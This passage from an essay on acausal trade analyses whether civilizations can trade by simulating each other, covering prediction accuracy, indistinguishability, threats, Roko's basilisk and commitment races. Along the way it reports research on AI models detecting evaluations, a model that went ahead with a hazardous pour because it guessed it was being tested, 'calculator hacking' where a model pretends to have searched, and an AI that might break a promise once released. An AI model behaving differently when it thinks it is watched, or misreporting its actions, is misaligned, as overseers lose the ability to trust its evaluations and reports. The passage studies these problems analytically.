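With this science, A would sort civilizations mainly by what they value and by whether they are able and willing to trade. Suppose advanced civilizations have only two likely outcomes. In one, people live happily in virtual worlds they believe are real. In the other, they live unhappy, ascetic lives in pursuit of the truth. The first civilization could let its people understand more of the world with little loss of happiness, and the second could make its people happier with little loss of truth. Each would gain a lot from the other's change.

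Ngo expects one cluster size to be best for trade. Civilizations very similar to A already do most of what A wants, and very different ones may be too alien to trade with. Ngo's example of a similar civilization is a version of humanity whose Industrial Revolution began in China. Humans could guess in detail what it would want, perhaps the preservation of Confucian teachings, but traditional Chinese values already have considerable influence on Earth, so humans have probably already made the easiest gains.

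The scheme works only if other civilizations roughly agree on who the possible partners are, so those that hope to trade have a reason to make themselves easy to predict.

Clusters solve the problem of having too many possible partners to simulate, but they can bring back free-riding. If A rewards a cluster for its average behaviour, a single member can defect and lose almost nothing. Ngo avoids this by assuming that civilizations accept a decision theory on which similar agents should choose as if they were choosing together. A causal reasoner would need another reason to cooperate, such as being unable to tell whether it is the typical member that A is simulating. The more varied the cluster, the fewer members would have that reason.

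The 2017 forum series on barriers to trade is more pessimistic about how much A could know. It warns that the other agents "exist only in our heads", and that traders should allow for their own biases when estimating which agents exist. Many agents may be too unusual for anyone to guess, have incompatible values or ideas of fairness, or be designed never to trade acausally. Each loss also reduces what the remaining agents contribute, because they gain less from the network. If each member contributes in proportion to the number of members, a network that loses half of them loses three-quarters of its total contributions. The series allows that there may be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

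### Would traders simulate a world like ours?

Davidson argues that a world like ours is "exactly the kind of thing you'd simulate" for acausal trade, because it is about to develop the ability to lock in deals. Traders would want to know who will hold power once AI can match humans at most tasks, what those people or systems will value, and whether they will want to trade.

Tallinn reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from a different puzzle. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 10^60 should suspect they've misunderstood the rules, and Tallinn finds it about as surprising to be alive just before machines transform the universe. It would be less surprising if such moments were common. Superintelligences may want to find one another, but light is too slow and can't reach the most distant ones, and travel wastes energy. They might simulate each other's origins instead, which would produce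 many copies of this period. Alien civilizations might also run such simulations out of curiosity. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that any such civilization would want to understand why it sees no others, and could simulate humanity to find out.

One reader of Tallinn's talk objected that if the number of simulated minds grows exponentially until the machines take over, the argument implies that a typical one should find itself a fraction of a second before that moment, not years or decades. The reader also wondered why superintelligences would devote many resources to the minds that came before them, when they presumably care more about those that came after. Someone replied that origins matter for working out which superintelligences one might encounter.

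That answer supports only part of Davidson's claim. Present-day humanity can't simulate anyone, so it can't yet follow the kind of conditional policy A is looking for. A simulation of this period would help A estimate what humanity's successors might want. To find out whether they would keep their side of a trade, A would have to continue the simulation into the period when they have enormous computers, which takes the most computation to simulate.

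Davidson also argues that it doesn't matter why someone runs a simulation of Earth. Even if they run it for entertainment, they can sell what they learn to neighbours who trade acausally, and the traders will then run fewer simulations of their own. Commenters objected that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. They also noted that someone making entertainment might rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, which would make the result a poor guide to real civilizations. And a simulation might run so late in its universe's history that few resources are left to trade, or everyone has locked in their deals.

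The commenter who raised the sampling problem also thought the post's title too confident. The commenter argued that every known decision theory has serious flaws, so no one can yet derive acausal trade from one, and that the simulators might not accept a theory that recommends it. The reply was that trade needs only some powerful agents to accept such a theory, and that even causal decision theory allows trade through simulations. The commenter still doubted that anyone could survey the plausible theories thoroughly enough to conclude this. For the first half-century of decision theory, no one had thought to investigate *updatelessness*, the idea of following the policy that would have seemed best before learning anything about one's own situation.

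## How faithful a simulation must be

A simulation of B must be accurate and indistinguishable from the original before A can base a trade on it. *Accuracy* is how often the simulation makes the same decision as the real B. Without it, A might make paperclips for a B that neglects the animals. *Indistinguishability* means that the simulated B can't tell its situation from the real B's. If the simulated B is a causal reasoner, it has a reason to cooperate only while this is true.

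A simulation can predict B accurately without making any agent unsure whether it is simulated, and the reverse is also possible. A table of statistics might predict B very well but contains nobody who could wonder whether they were real. In the dispute with Soares about AI takeovers, the real AI and the simulated one had different goals, but neither could tell which it was.

### The accuracy condition

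Suppose A cooperates whenever its simulation shows B cooperating. Let t be the chance that A recognises a cooperator, and f the chance that A mistakes a defector for one. If B cooperates, it expects t·b − c. If it defects, it expects f·b. Cooperating is better if

(t − f)·b > c.

In the running example, the gap between t and f must be more than 1/3. If A makes both mistakes equally often, its accuracy a is equal to t and to 1 − f, so the gap is 2a − 1. Accuracy must therefore exceed (1 + c/b)/2, which is 2/3 in the example. With the usual payoffs in Newcomb's problem, b is $1 million and c is $1,000, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

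B's incentive to cooperate depends only on how much more often the simulator trusts cooperators than defectors, so high overall accuracy can be useless. If 99 percent of civilizations defect, a simulator that predicts defection for everyone is right 99 percent of the time but gives B no reason to cooperate. A simulator that recognises every cooperator but wrongly trusts 60 percent of defectors does give B a reason, because it trusts cooperators 40 percentage points more often than defectors.

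False positives are a bigger problem for A than for B. Suppose A considers 10,000 civilizations, of which 100 cooperate with anyone they take for a cooperator, and that t is 95 percent and f is 5 percent. The gap of 0.9 between t and f is more than enough to motivate B. But A loses 590 by making paperclips for 95 cooperators and 495 defectors. If the cooperators also recognise A 95 percent of the time, 95 of them help it, and it gains only 285. A would break even if it reduced f to about 1.9 percent. When most possible partners would never trade, a simulation can therefore be accurate enough to motivate B but not accurate enough for A to use.

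Nested simulations make mistakes more likely. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and each simulated run has a chance e of giving the opposite of the right move. The probability x that a run cooperates then satisfies

x = ε + (1 − ε)·[(1 − e)·x + e·(1 − x)].

If e and ε are both 1 percent, the FairBots cooperate only about 67 percent of the time, because the average chain has 99 nested runs in which something can go wrong. Raising ε to 1/2 while keeping e at 1 percent shortens the average chain to one nested run, which takes less computation and raises cooperation to about 99 percent.

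### Who accepts this calculation

If B is an evidential reasoner, it treats its choice as evidence about what A's simulation shows, so it expects paperclips with probability t if it cooperates and f if it defects. B doesn't care whether A uses a full simulation or a rough model.

A causal reasoner that is sure it is the original, and not a simulation, rejects the calculation even if A is never wrong. Its choice can't change what A does, so t and f don't affect its decision.

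The two kinds of reasoner can still reach the same condition if the causal reasoner might be the simulated instance. A judge with rates t and f behaves like one that runs a perfect simulation with probability t − f and otherwise decides without regard to B. For a causal thirder who is simulated with probability s, the condition was s·b > c. Replacing s with t − f gives the accuracy condition, (t − f)·b > c, provided that A's mistakes come from runs in which it didn't simulate B.

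Causal reasoners can sometimes do better by committing in advance. Someone who expects a Newcomb predictor to study them next week has a causal reason to become a one-boxer today, because the predictor will see the change. This doesn't help B, because nothing B does can affect A or A's simulation. An updateless agent can accept the calculation without that causal link if it regards A's prediction as depending on the policy it chooses.

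### What A has to copy

A has to reproduce whatever affects B's decision, including B's values, reasoning and beliefs about A, but not the rest of B's universe. Kovařík and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents that share their source code could keep much of it private, just as people can show that they have no plans to betray a partner without revealing their bank password.

Some forum writers think A could copy much less. One has proposed that large agents don't need to model each other, only a small "contract", a simple computation that each of them allows to influence its behaviour, much as laws and moral norms guide people who know little about one another. The contract gives the same answers wherever anyone runs it. A would need to understand the contract and have some idea of how many agents follow it.

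Another participant asked how anyone could know that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who wasted resources on it. Someone replied that the contract only requires reasoning about the whole class of such agents, for example about whether there are enough of them. This leaves the problem unsolved, because A can use a model of the contract to predict what a follower would do, but t and f depend on how well A can tell followers from everyone else.

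The sceptic suggested a different shortcut for agents that are now too large to simulate but were once small. A could simulate a young B and see whether it commits itself to becoming an agent that keeps bargains. But B would have to commit itself early, when it knows least and is most likely to choose badly.

### Errors that more runs don't remove

If a single simulation isn't accurate enough, A can run several and use the majority result. Suppose each one is right 60 percent of the time, which is too low for the running example. If their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 68 percent of the time, which is just enough, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

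But the errors may have a common cause. If there is a 40 percent chance that A has misunderstood B's values, and that misunderstanding would make every simulation give the wrong answer, running a million simulations is no better than running one. A forum commenter argued more generally that someone who invents minds to learn about a distant world can only draw on their existing picture of that world. A can use a simulation to work out what follows from its beliefs about B, much as a computer can find the millionth digit of pi, but not to discover that those beliefs are false.

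A simulation's surroundings can cause errors even if the simulated mind is an exact copy. OpenAI's researchers met this problem when predicting how often a new AI model would misbehave after its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared its behaviour in these simulations with its behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

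The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time for types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Their largest error for the model GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

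Williams and colleagues traced their worst errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in real use. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More conversations in the same flawed environment wouldn't have helped. Similarly, A could simulate B's mind perfectly and still predict the wrong decision because it had slightly misjudged what B would see.

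### Predicting unfamiliar agents

The OpenAI researchers had access to the model they wanted to predict. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied a case closer to A's, in which the predictor can't see the other agent's code or instructions. The agents played two kinds of game. In bargaining, they divided a sum of money that lost value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller, each with a private valuation of the goods, haggled over the price.

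The researchers trained the predictor on games between 13 agents, each based on a different leading language model. They then tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. These agents all used the same small family of models but had different instructions and control programs. For each new agent, the researchers gave the predictor between 0 and 16 earlier games, and it predicted whether the agent would accept its opponent's latest offer.

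The researchers measured how often the predictor gave a higher score to a randomly chosen acceptance than to a randomly chosen rejection. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| | No earlier games | 16 earlier games |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Negotiation | 0.81 | 0.85 |

These results translate roughly into the terms of the accuracy condition. If the predictor's scores for acceptances and rejections follow bell curves of equal width, a result of 0.83 allows a gap between t and f of up to about 0.50, and 0.67 allows a gap of up to about 0.24. Accepting an offer isn't the same as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the predictor did as well there, it would pass the 1/3 threshold after 16 bargaining games but not before any.

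A model's similarity to the agents did not ensure that it could predict them well. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family of models the students had used, to predict the agents' decisions directly. Without earlier games to draw on, it did no better than guessing in negotiation, and even after 16 games it did worse than the trained predictor. When the researchers removed facts the agents could see, such as the current offer and the round number, one version of the predictor's score fell from 0.83 to 0.62 in negotiation.

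*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) considers AI models that must predict each other without communicating, in games where their interests partly conflict. Commenting on someone else's experiment, Chan argues that different models need more than a willingness to cooperate with similar reasoners. They also need abilities that may be quite advanced, and a model that simply assumes others will reason as it does may be exploited. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5, a leading model at the time, had this weakness. Such a model in effect has a very high f, because it mistakes defectors for cooperators.

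These findings apply most directly to AI agents that trade with each other on Earth. Shapira and colleagues say their method needs a relevant population to learn from, and theirs consisted entirely of agents built on language models. A has never watched B play a game, and the only civilization it knows well may be its own. A is therefore worse off than the predictor in the "no earlier games" column, which still had thousands of decisions by comparable agents to learn from.

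### Could a simulated party always tell?

Even if A predicts B accurately, it might fail to give B a motive to cooperate if a simulated B could recognise that it was simulated. Kovařík and colleagues discuss the objection that no simulation could, even in principle, be indistinguishable from reality to the agent inside it. For example, someone might hold that a simulated mind can't be conscious and that a conscious agent knows it is conscious, so a conscious agent could rule out being simulated.

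They reply that this objection is hard to apply to AI agents, even if it has merit for humans. An AI agent already runs on a computer and receives all its information about the world as a stream of bits. The same computer could run it in a simulated environment and, in principle, send it exactly the same bits. Even if advanced AIs could tell the difference, many simpler agents can't, and a programmer could make such an agent take the uncertainty into account. The practical question is then whether any agent is both capable enough for a given task and simple enough to simulate without its noticing.

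B might be a biological civilization, so the reply about bits may not apply to it. But being sure it was conscious wouldn't help B to trade. If B defected for that reason, an accurate simulation of B would reason the same way and defect too, whether or not the simulation was conscious. The same problem arises with Williamson's view of evidence.

The other objection is that, in practice, a simulation can't be made indistinguishable from reality. A capable agent could choose an experiment at random, and the simulator would need a convincing result ready for whatever it chose. Kovařík and colleagues take this objection more seriously, but they describe a case where the problem doesn't arise. Alice and Bob let Cecile donate to charity on their behalf. Each of their programs receives only a list of numbers, the results of the simulations below it, and returns a number between 0 and 100,000. Unless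 Cecile's computer has a security flaw, no program can find out whether its answer will set the real donation.

The task would be much harder if the agents had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, because Cecile would then need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovařík and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply with how much the agent interacts with the world. It probably also depends on how hard the agent tries to find out where it is.

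B could make itself easier to simulate by leaving the decision about the animals to a program as isolated as Alice's and Bob's. A would then need to simulate only that program, which could not find out by experiment whether it was in a simulation. But A would also have to predict that B would set up the program and follow its decision, which again requires knowing something about the rest of B.

Another approach is to discourage the simulated party from testing whether it is simulated. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes that simulators reward an AI only if it commits to sparing humans before it tries to find out. The simulation then only has to fool an AI that has just taken over, not the far more capable one it could become. The AI may later conclude that it is not in a simulation, since simulators would be unlikely to build such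 a large world, but by then it will have committed to sparing humans. The same rule might work if B is a young civilization, but a mature one has probably already run many of the experiments that would expose a simulation, for other reasons.

### How much suspicion a trade can survive

Indistinguishability doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose B thinks it equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and then examines its surroundings with a test that is right with probability d in either case. If its surroundings pass as real, its credence in being simulated falls from 1/2 to 1 − d. A causal reasoner that cares only about the real world still cooperates if this is more than c/(b + c), so the limit is

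d < b/(b + c).

In the running example, B keeps cooperating if its test for being in a simulation is right less than 75 percent of the time. Above 75 percent, B cooperates when its surroundings look simulated and defects when they look real. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, the simulated B cooperates in nine runs out of ten, while the original B defects nine times out of ten. A simulation that B can detect this reliably is therefore a poor predictor of what the original B does, even if it copies B's mind perfectly.

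Volkswagen exploited this problem, in a scandal that became public in 2015. Tewolde and colleagues recall that some of its diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. They add that an agent under test must also forget any earlier simulated runs. In the trade, a simulated B that remembered an earlier run would know it wasn't the original.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models recognise tests. It gave them records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On the scale that Shapira and colleagues used, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. If the scores again follow bell curves, the models' yes-or-no answers would be right between about 69 and 81 percent of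 the time, a range that includes the 75 percent limit.

Models seem much less suspicious when nobody asks them. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-reply tasks and 6 percent of tasks in which they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images weren't photorealistic. Similarly, in the simulated computer systems used for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), every model except GPT-6 Astra described the services around it as real more often than as simulated.

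A model's internal activity may also reflect the difference between a test and real use, even when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with scores above 0.7.

The results from models that were asked directly are the better guide to the trade, because B has every reason to ask itself whether it is simulated. But Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly, and those models had learned from human writing what real use looks like, whereas a simulated B has no other world to compare with its own. If A gives B's sun the wrong colour, the simulated B grows up under a sun of that colour. The mistake might make A's prediction less accurate, but B could detect the simulation only from inconsistencies or missing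 detail.

An agent that suspects a test also doesn't always act differently. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test (24 percent of episodes) than when it didn't (39 percent). But in another episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the hazardous pour.

### Cheap simulations are the easiest to detect

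A simulator can make its simulation more convincing by using more computation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had one AI model invent the surroundings of another. In the setup that used more computation, the simulating model wrote four drafts of each step, revised each draft twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and kept the one that the copy rated most realistic. This took about as much computation as extending the test from 30 turns to 235.

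The researchers then showed the tested model a simulated record and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated record half the time. With the extra computation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 26 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2 to 7 percent. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that the more realistic tests strayed further from the behaviour they were meant to examine. A could have the same problem if it let B's simulated history unfold naturally, because B might never face the decision that A wanted to see.

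Williams and colleagues came much closer to half when they simulated the tools that a coding agent used. Another model had to pick out the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to live services. A has no such records of B's world, so it would have to make up for their absence with computation.

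If A leaves out detail to save computation, it may lose the trade. If it simulates B's mind in crude surroundings, B can tell that it is in a simulation, and A learns only how B behaves when it knows that someone is watching. If A uses a table of statistics instead of simulating B's mind, B can't detect it, but a causal reasoner then has no motive to cooperate. Matolcsi suggests as a last resort that simulators set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it builds an AI, and watch with tiny robots. The surroundings would then be physically real, but each run would take up a planet.

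How much detail A can afford to leave out depends on the size of the bargain.

| b divided by c | Accuracy A needs, with equal error rates | How often B's test can be right before B defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 66.7% | Below 75% |
| 10 | Above 55% | Below 90.9% |
| 99 | Above 50.5% | Below 99% |

If B gives up little by cooperating compared with what it gets from A, it still has a reason to cooperate even if the simulation is wrong almost half the time and B recognizes it as a simulation in most cases. In the running example, where B gets only three times what it gives up, the most capable of the AI models that Li and colleagues tested might already be too good at telling a test from real use for simulation to give it that reason.

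## Hostile and deceptive counterparties

A may end up worse off for simulating B, even if the simulation is accurate and B can't detect it. B may know that A is likely to simulate it, and may choose its behaviour to influence A. Trade depends on this influence, since B tends animals partly in the hope that A is simulating it. But a hostile partner can use the same influence against A.

### Commitments that work only if someone looks

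Kovařík and colleagues describe a small game in which the player who can simulate the other would prefer not to have that ability. In the version below, A picks a row and B picks a column. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B picks Left | B picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| A picks Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A picks Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, B does better by picking Left, whatever A does. B gets 3 instead of 2 if A picks Up, and 1 instead of 0 if A picks Down. A can work this out and picks Down in response, so A gets 2 and B gets 1.

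Now suppose A can see B's choice before making its own. If B picks Left, A still responds with Down and B still gets 1. If B picks Right, A's best response is Up, which gives A 1 and B 2. B therefore picks Right, and A's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Right was a bad choice for B when A couldn't see it, but it now works as a commitment because A sees it and adapts.

A can choose not to simulate B. If simulation is free, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If B picks Right by mistake even once in a million games, A does slightly better by simulating than by picking Down blindly. A will then always simulate, which gives B a reason to pick Right deliberately. A has some protection if simulating slightly reduces its payoff. If the reduction is 0.1, simulating is worthwhile only if B picks Right more than 10 percent of the time. But there is then also a bad equilibrium, in which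 A simulates half the time and gets only 0.95.

B's choice depends on how often it expects A to look. Suppose A looks with probability s and otherwise picks Down. Left always gives B a payoff of 1, while Right gives it 2s on average, so Right is better only if A looks more than half the time. A can safely look less often than that, as long as B can predict how often A looks.

Simulating an opponent can sometimes help in contests of this kind. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The game has one equilibrium that favours the first driver, one that favours the second, and a third in which both choose at random and do worse than in either of the others. Kovařík and colleagues note that if someone paid one driver to simulate the other, only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver would remain. The simulator would be worse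 off if they would otherwise have won, but better off if both drivers would otherwise have chosen at random.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave similar advice about extortion in 2010. He told people not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give those blackmailers a motive, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. An extortionist, like B in the game, gains from making a commitment only if the victim sees it and adapts to it.

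A can't fully follow this advice and still trade, because it finds willing partners by looking and can't always tell beforehand which agents are extortionists. A could instead change how it responds to what it sees. The game assumes that A always makes its best response. If A would pick Down even after seeing Right, B would get 0 from Right and 1 from Left, so B would pick Left. A could then look as often as it liked.

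### Refusing threats

Suppose B threatens to make animals suffer unless A makes paperclips. This counts as a threat here if carrying it out would leave B worse off and B would have no reason to do so if nobody ever gave in. A bank that warns it will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying the mortgage isn't making this kind of threat, because it gets the house. A borrower who ignored the warning on principle would lose their home.

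Say that carrying out the threat costs B 1 and that A's paperclips are worth 3 to B. If A gives in with probability y, and B carries out the threat whenever A refuses, the threat is worth

3y − (1 − y) = 4y − 1

to B, so it is worth making only if y is above 1/4. To give in, A must have modelled B in enough detail to know about the threat, and it must also be willing to yield. If half of the civilizations like A have modelled B, and 40 percent of those would yield, then y is 0.2 and B does better by leaving them alone. If A would never yield, the threat is a certain loss of 1.

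Yudkowsky recommended accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all attempts at blackmail. This policy deters B from making a threat only if B predicts that A will ignore it. If B's model of A is poor, B may make the threat anyway and carry it out when A refuses. The policy also doesn't deter an agent that wants animals to suffer for its own reasons, since that agent needs no concession from A.

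Distance also protects A, because A will never find out whether B carried out its threat. B would most like A to believe the threat and give in, but if A refuses, B can save its resources by doing nothing. A therefore has reason to worry only if its model of B is good enough to show that B would go through with the threat.

A causal reasoner that was sure it was the original would never carry out the threat, because harming animals after A has refused can't make A give in. Simulation can change this, just as it can make a causal reasoner cooperate. If B might be the instance that A is watching, carrying out the threat could cause A to yield in the real world. With credence q in being that instance, B expects to gain 3q − (1 − q) by carrying it out, which is positive if q is above 1/4, the same threshold as for cooperating in the running example. By simulating B, A may give it a reason to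 carry out its threats as well as keep its promises. B has no such reason if A would refuse whatever the simulation showed.

Unlike the threat that Elga's Philosophy Defense Force made to Dr. Evil, this one works even if A doesn't care about its own safety, because the threatened harm is to animals in the real world.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat is *Roko's basilisk*. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI with good intentions might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people give more, which would make a good future more likely. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they could better imagine how it would decide.

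*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI that might reason this way. Later accounts often described his post as the opposite, an attempt to frighten people into donating. Other users mostly rejected the argument, replying that once the AI existed, punishing people would use up resources without changing what they had done. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years, which drew far more attention to it.

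In 2014, Yudkowsky argued that the threat would fail even if the AI didn't use causal decision theory. A person could be blackmailed only if they knew enough about the AI to tell whether it would carry out the punishment or only let people believe it would. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had this knowledge or could get it by trying. A person who imagines a superintelligence has nothing like A's simulation of B, so they give it no reason to carry out the punishment.

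Critch thinks distant civilizations would do better to reason about each other than to simulate each other. He also believes that no idea about acausal trade is powerfully dangerous once someone thinks it through carefully. He had heard that thinking about the subject harmed some people's mental health, and he blames a focus on the worst possible trade with a single imagined partner. He suggests asking instead what most civilizations would find acceptable. He expects many of them to share norms about respecting boundaries, such as not interfering in another's domain without consent, and thinks they could refuse to deal with civilizations that break these norms.

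Yudkowsky's point about missing knowledge is enough to answer the basilisk as a threat to people living now. Critch's claim about shared norms is harder to assess, and it matters more for civilizations that can simulate each other. One reader objected that most of these agents may be AIs that escaped their makers' control, and that what they would agree on is hard to guess. Critch doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey these norms.

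### Racing to commit first

A's policy of refusal removes B's motive to threaten if B takes that policy as given when deciding whether to threaten. But B can also adopt a policy of carrying out its threats whatever A's policy is. If A takes B's policy as given, A does better to yield, so each side wants its own policy to be the fixed one.

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a forum post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how agents that choose only by expected consequences could end up in disaster. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Each therefore has an incentive to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to. "Before" here refers to the order in which an agent learns and commits, not to clock time, since two civilizations in separate universes may have no common clock. A civilization that has bound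 itself before learning of the other's commitment won't give way to it.

Everyone would benefit if all agents learned more before making commitments, but each agent gains an advantage by committing early. In the post's example, two AIs each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, each judges the other to be a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

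One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. The post replies that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when the agent knows least. It also argues that AIs could bind themselves much more firmly than people can, by changing their own code. As a toddler, for example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she couldn't make herself carry it out.

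Updateless agents can avoid some foolish commitments by choosing a policy that covers many possible situations. But DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that they have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on one another's. Suppose B threatens to punish A for refusing a demand. If A refuses regardless of the threat, and B carries it out regardless of whether it could have changed A's decision, both lose. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

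*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* also doubts that superintelligences will surely be clever enough to coordinate. It grants that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to humans, but denies that this guarantees coordination. It also suggests that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and because they fail to coordinate more often.

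Potential victims may have an advantage if many of them refuse together, because a threatener then gains little by finding the few that would yield. But a threatener can try to seem as unresponsive as a falling boulder, which people dodge without worrying that dodging will encourage more boulders. A would have to work out whether something became unresponsive because others give way to unresponsive things. If so, giving way would reward it.

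Another possible defence is for A to make its own commitments before simulating anyone. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this in April 2025, but its author stopped relying on it within days, after finding a potentially fatal flaw. One problem is that if both sides use the defence, each commits itself without knowing what the other has committed to. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

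Yudkowsky has described another way to limit the damage, which is to reject unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. The second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers $4 and would keep $6. The second player then accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the first player expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by being unfair. If the first player sincerely believes $6 is a fair share, the two still reach a deal about five times in six. The second player would accept an offer of $1 slightly less than five times in nine.

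The same rule works for Chicken. Suppose a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and each gets −100 in a crash. If B is committed to going straight and A swerves 97 percent of the time, B's average payoff is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair 2. A needs to know B's payoffs to work out how often it can safely give in, and an unlucky draw still leads to a crash.

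### Trades on unfair terms

B can also demand a better deal without threatening harm. The same prospect of mutual defection that sustains cooperation in recursive simulations can enforce unequal terms. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, one agent has to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations beneath them is divisible by ten.

Suppose A has to accept these terms, and each attempt to run another simulation succeeds with probability 0.99. The real agents are then at one of the unfair levels about 10.5 percent of the time. In the running example, A expects about 1.69 and B about 2.10, instead of 2 each. A still does better by accepting than by triggering mutual defection, which would leave it with 0.

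B could demand much more. If B exploits A in a fraction x of cases, A expects 2 − 3x and B expects 2 + x. A's payoff is above 0 when x is below 2/3, so B could in principle take almost 2.67 and leave A with almost nothing. By the folk theorem, such a deal can be an equilibrium if further simulations are likely enough.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, if A considered 2 each fair, it would accept the demand about every tenth level slightly less than 95 percent of the time. B's expected payoff would then be slightly less than 2, and A's about 1.6. A would accept the most extreme demand slightly less than 75 percent of the time. In both cases, B would do at least as well by offering equal terms.

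Kovařík and colleagues expect recursive simulation to make everyone better off in practice because it is voluntary. To take part, a player has to hand its decision to an AI agent that the device can simulate. Players are unlikely to do this unless they expect to do better than they would without the device. If their alternative is mutual defection, they would turn down any arrangement that gave them less than 0.

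This argument rules out deals that leave someone worse off than before, but not deals that divide the gains unfairly. A player with no better alternative would accept the demand concerning every tenth level, since 1.69 is more than 0. It might even accept 0.01.

The argument also assumes that someone asks the players for permission, but A can simulate B without it. B can still refuse a simple exchange of paperclips and animals, because A can't make the real B spend anything. If A offers bad terms, B can leave the animals alone and get 0, the same as if nobody had simulated it.

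If A can do something that B hates, B no longer has this protection. Suppose A can also destroy beautiful paperclips in its own universe, which leaves B with −5. The folk theorem guarantees only that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which for B is now −5. In one possible equilibrium, B always tends animals and A never makes paperclips, so A gets 3 and B gets −1. B accepts this because −1 is better than −5, although it would have been better off if neither civilization had ever thought about the other.

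B never chose to play this game, and it can't leave by declining to simulate A, because A may still expect B to yield. B can protect itself only by being an agent that A predicts will refuse, so the two are again competing to fix their policies first. Being free not to simulate its partners therefore gives a civilization some protection if they can only offer it things, but much less if they can also harm what it cares about.

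### Partners that behave well only when watched

A dishonest partner, B, might accept fair terms in A's simulation and break them in reality. B can't do this deliberately if it can't tell whether it is simulated or real. But B might become more certain of this over time, and A sees only the part of B's life that the simulation covers.

A forum discussion of bargains with AIs describes an AI that wants paperclips and promises to spend half the universe on things that humans value if people release it. They think there is a 50 percent chance that it is honest, which makes releasing it worth a quarter of the universe on average. But any AI that wanted paperclips could make the same promise, and one that broke it would get twice as many paperclips. If people can't tell honest AIs from dishonest ones, whether they release an AI doesn't depend on whether it would keep its promise, so their decision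 gives the AI no reason to keep it. They would need to know how the AI would decide long after its release.

A has the same problem if it stops its simulation once B has promised to tend animals. A would do better to base its decision on what B does at the last moment when B could still back out. If B has to keep its promise for a billion years, the simulation might need to be enormously long. A might save computation by stopping at a random point, so that B always had some reason to think A was still watching. But B's reason to behave well would weaken as B became more confident that it was real.

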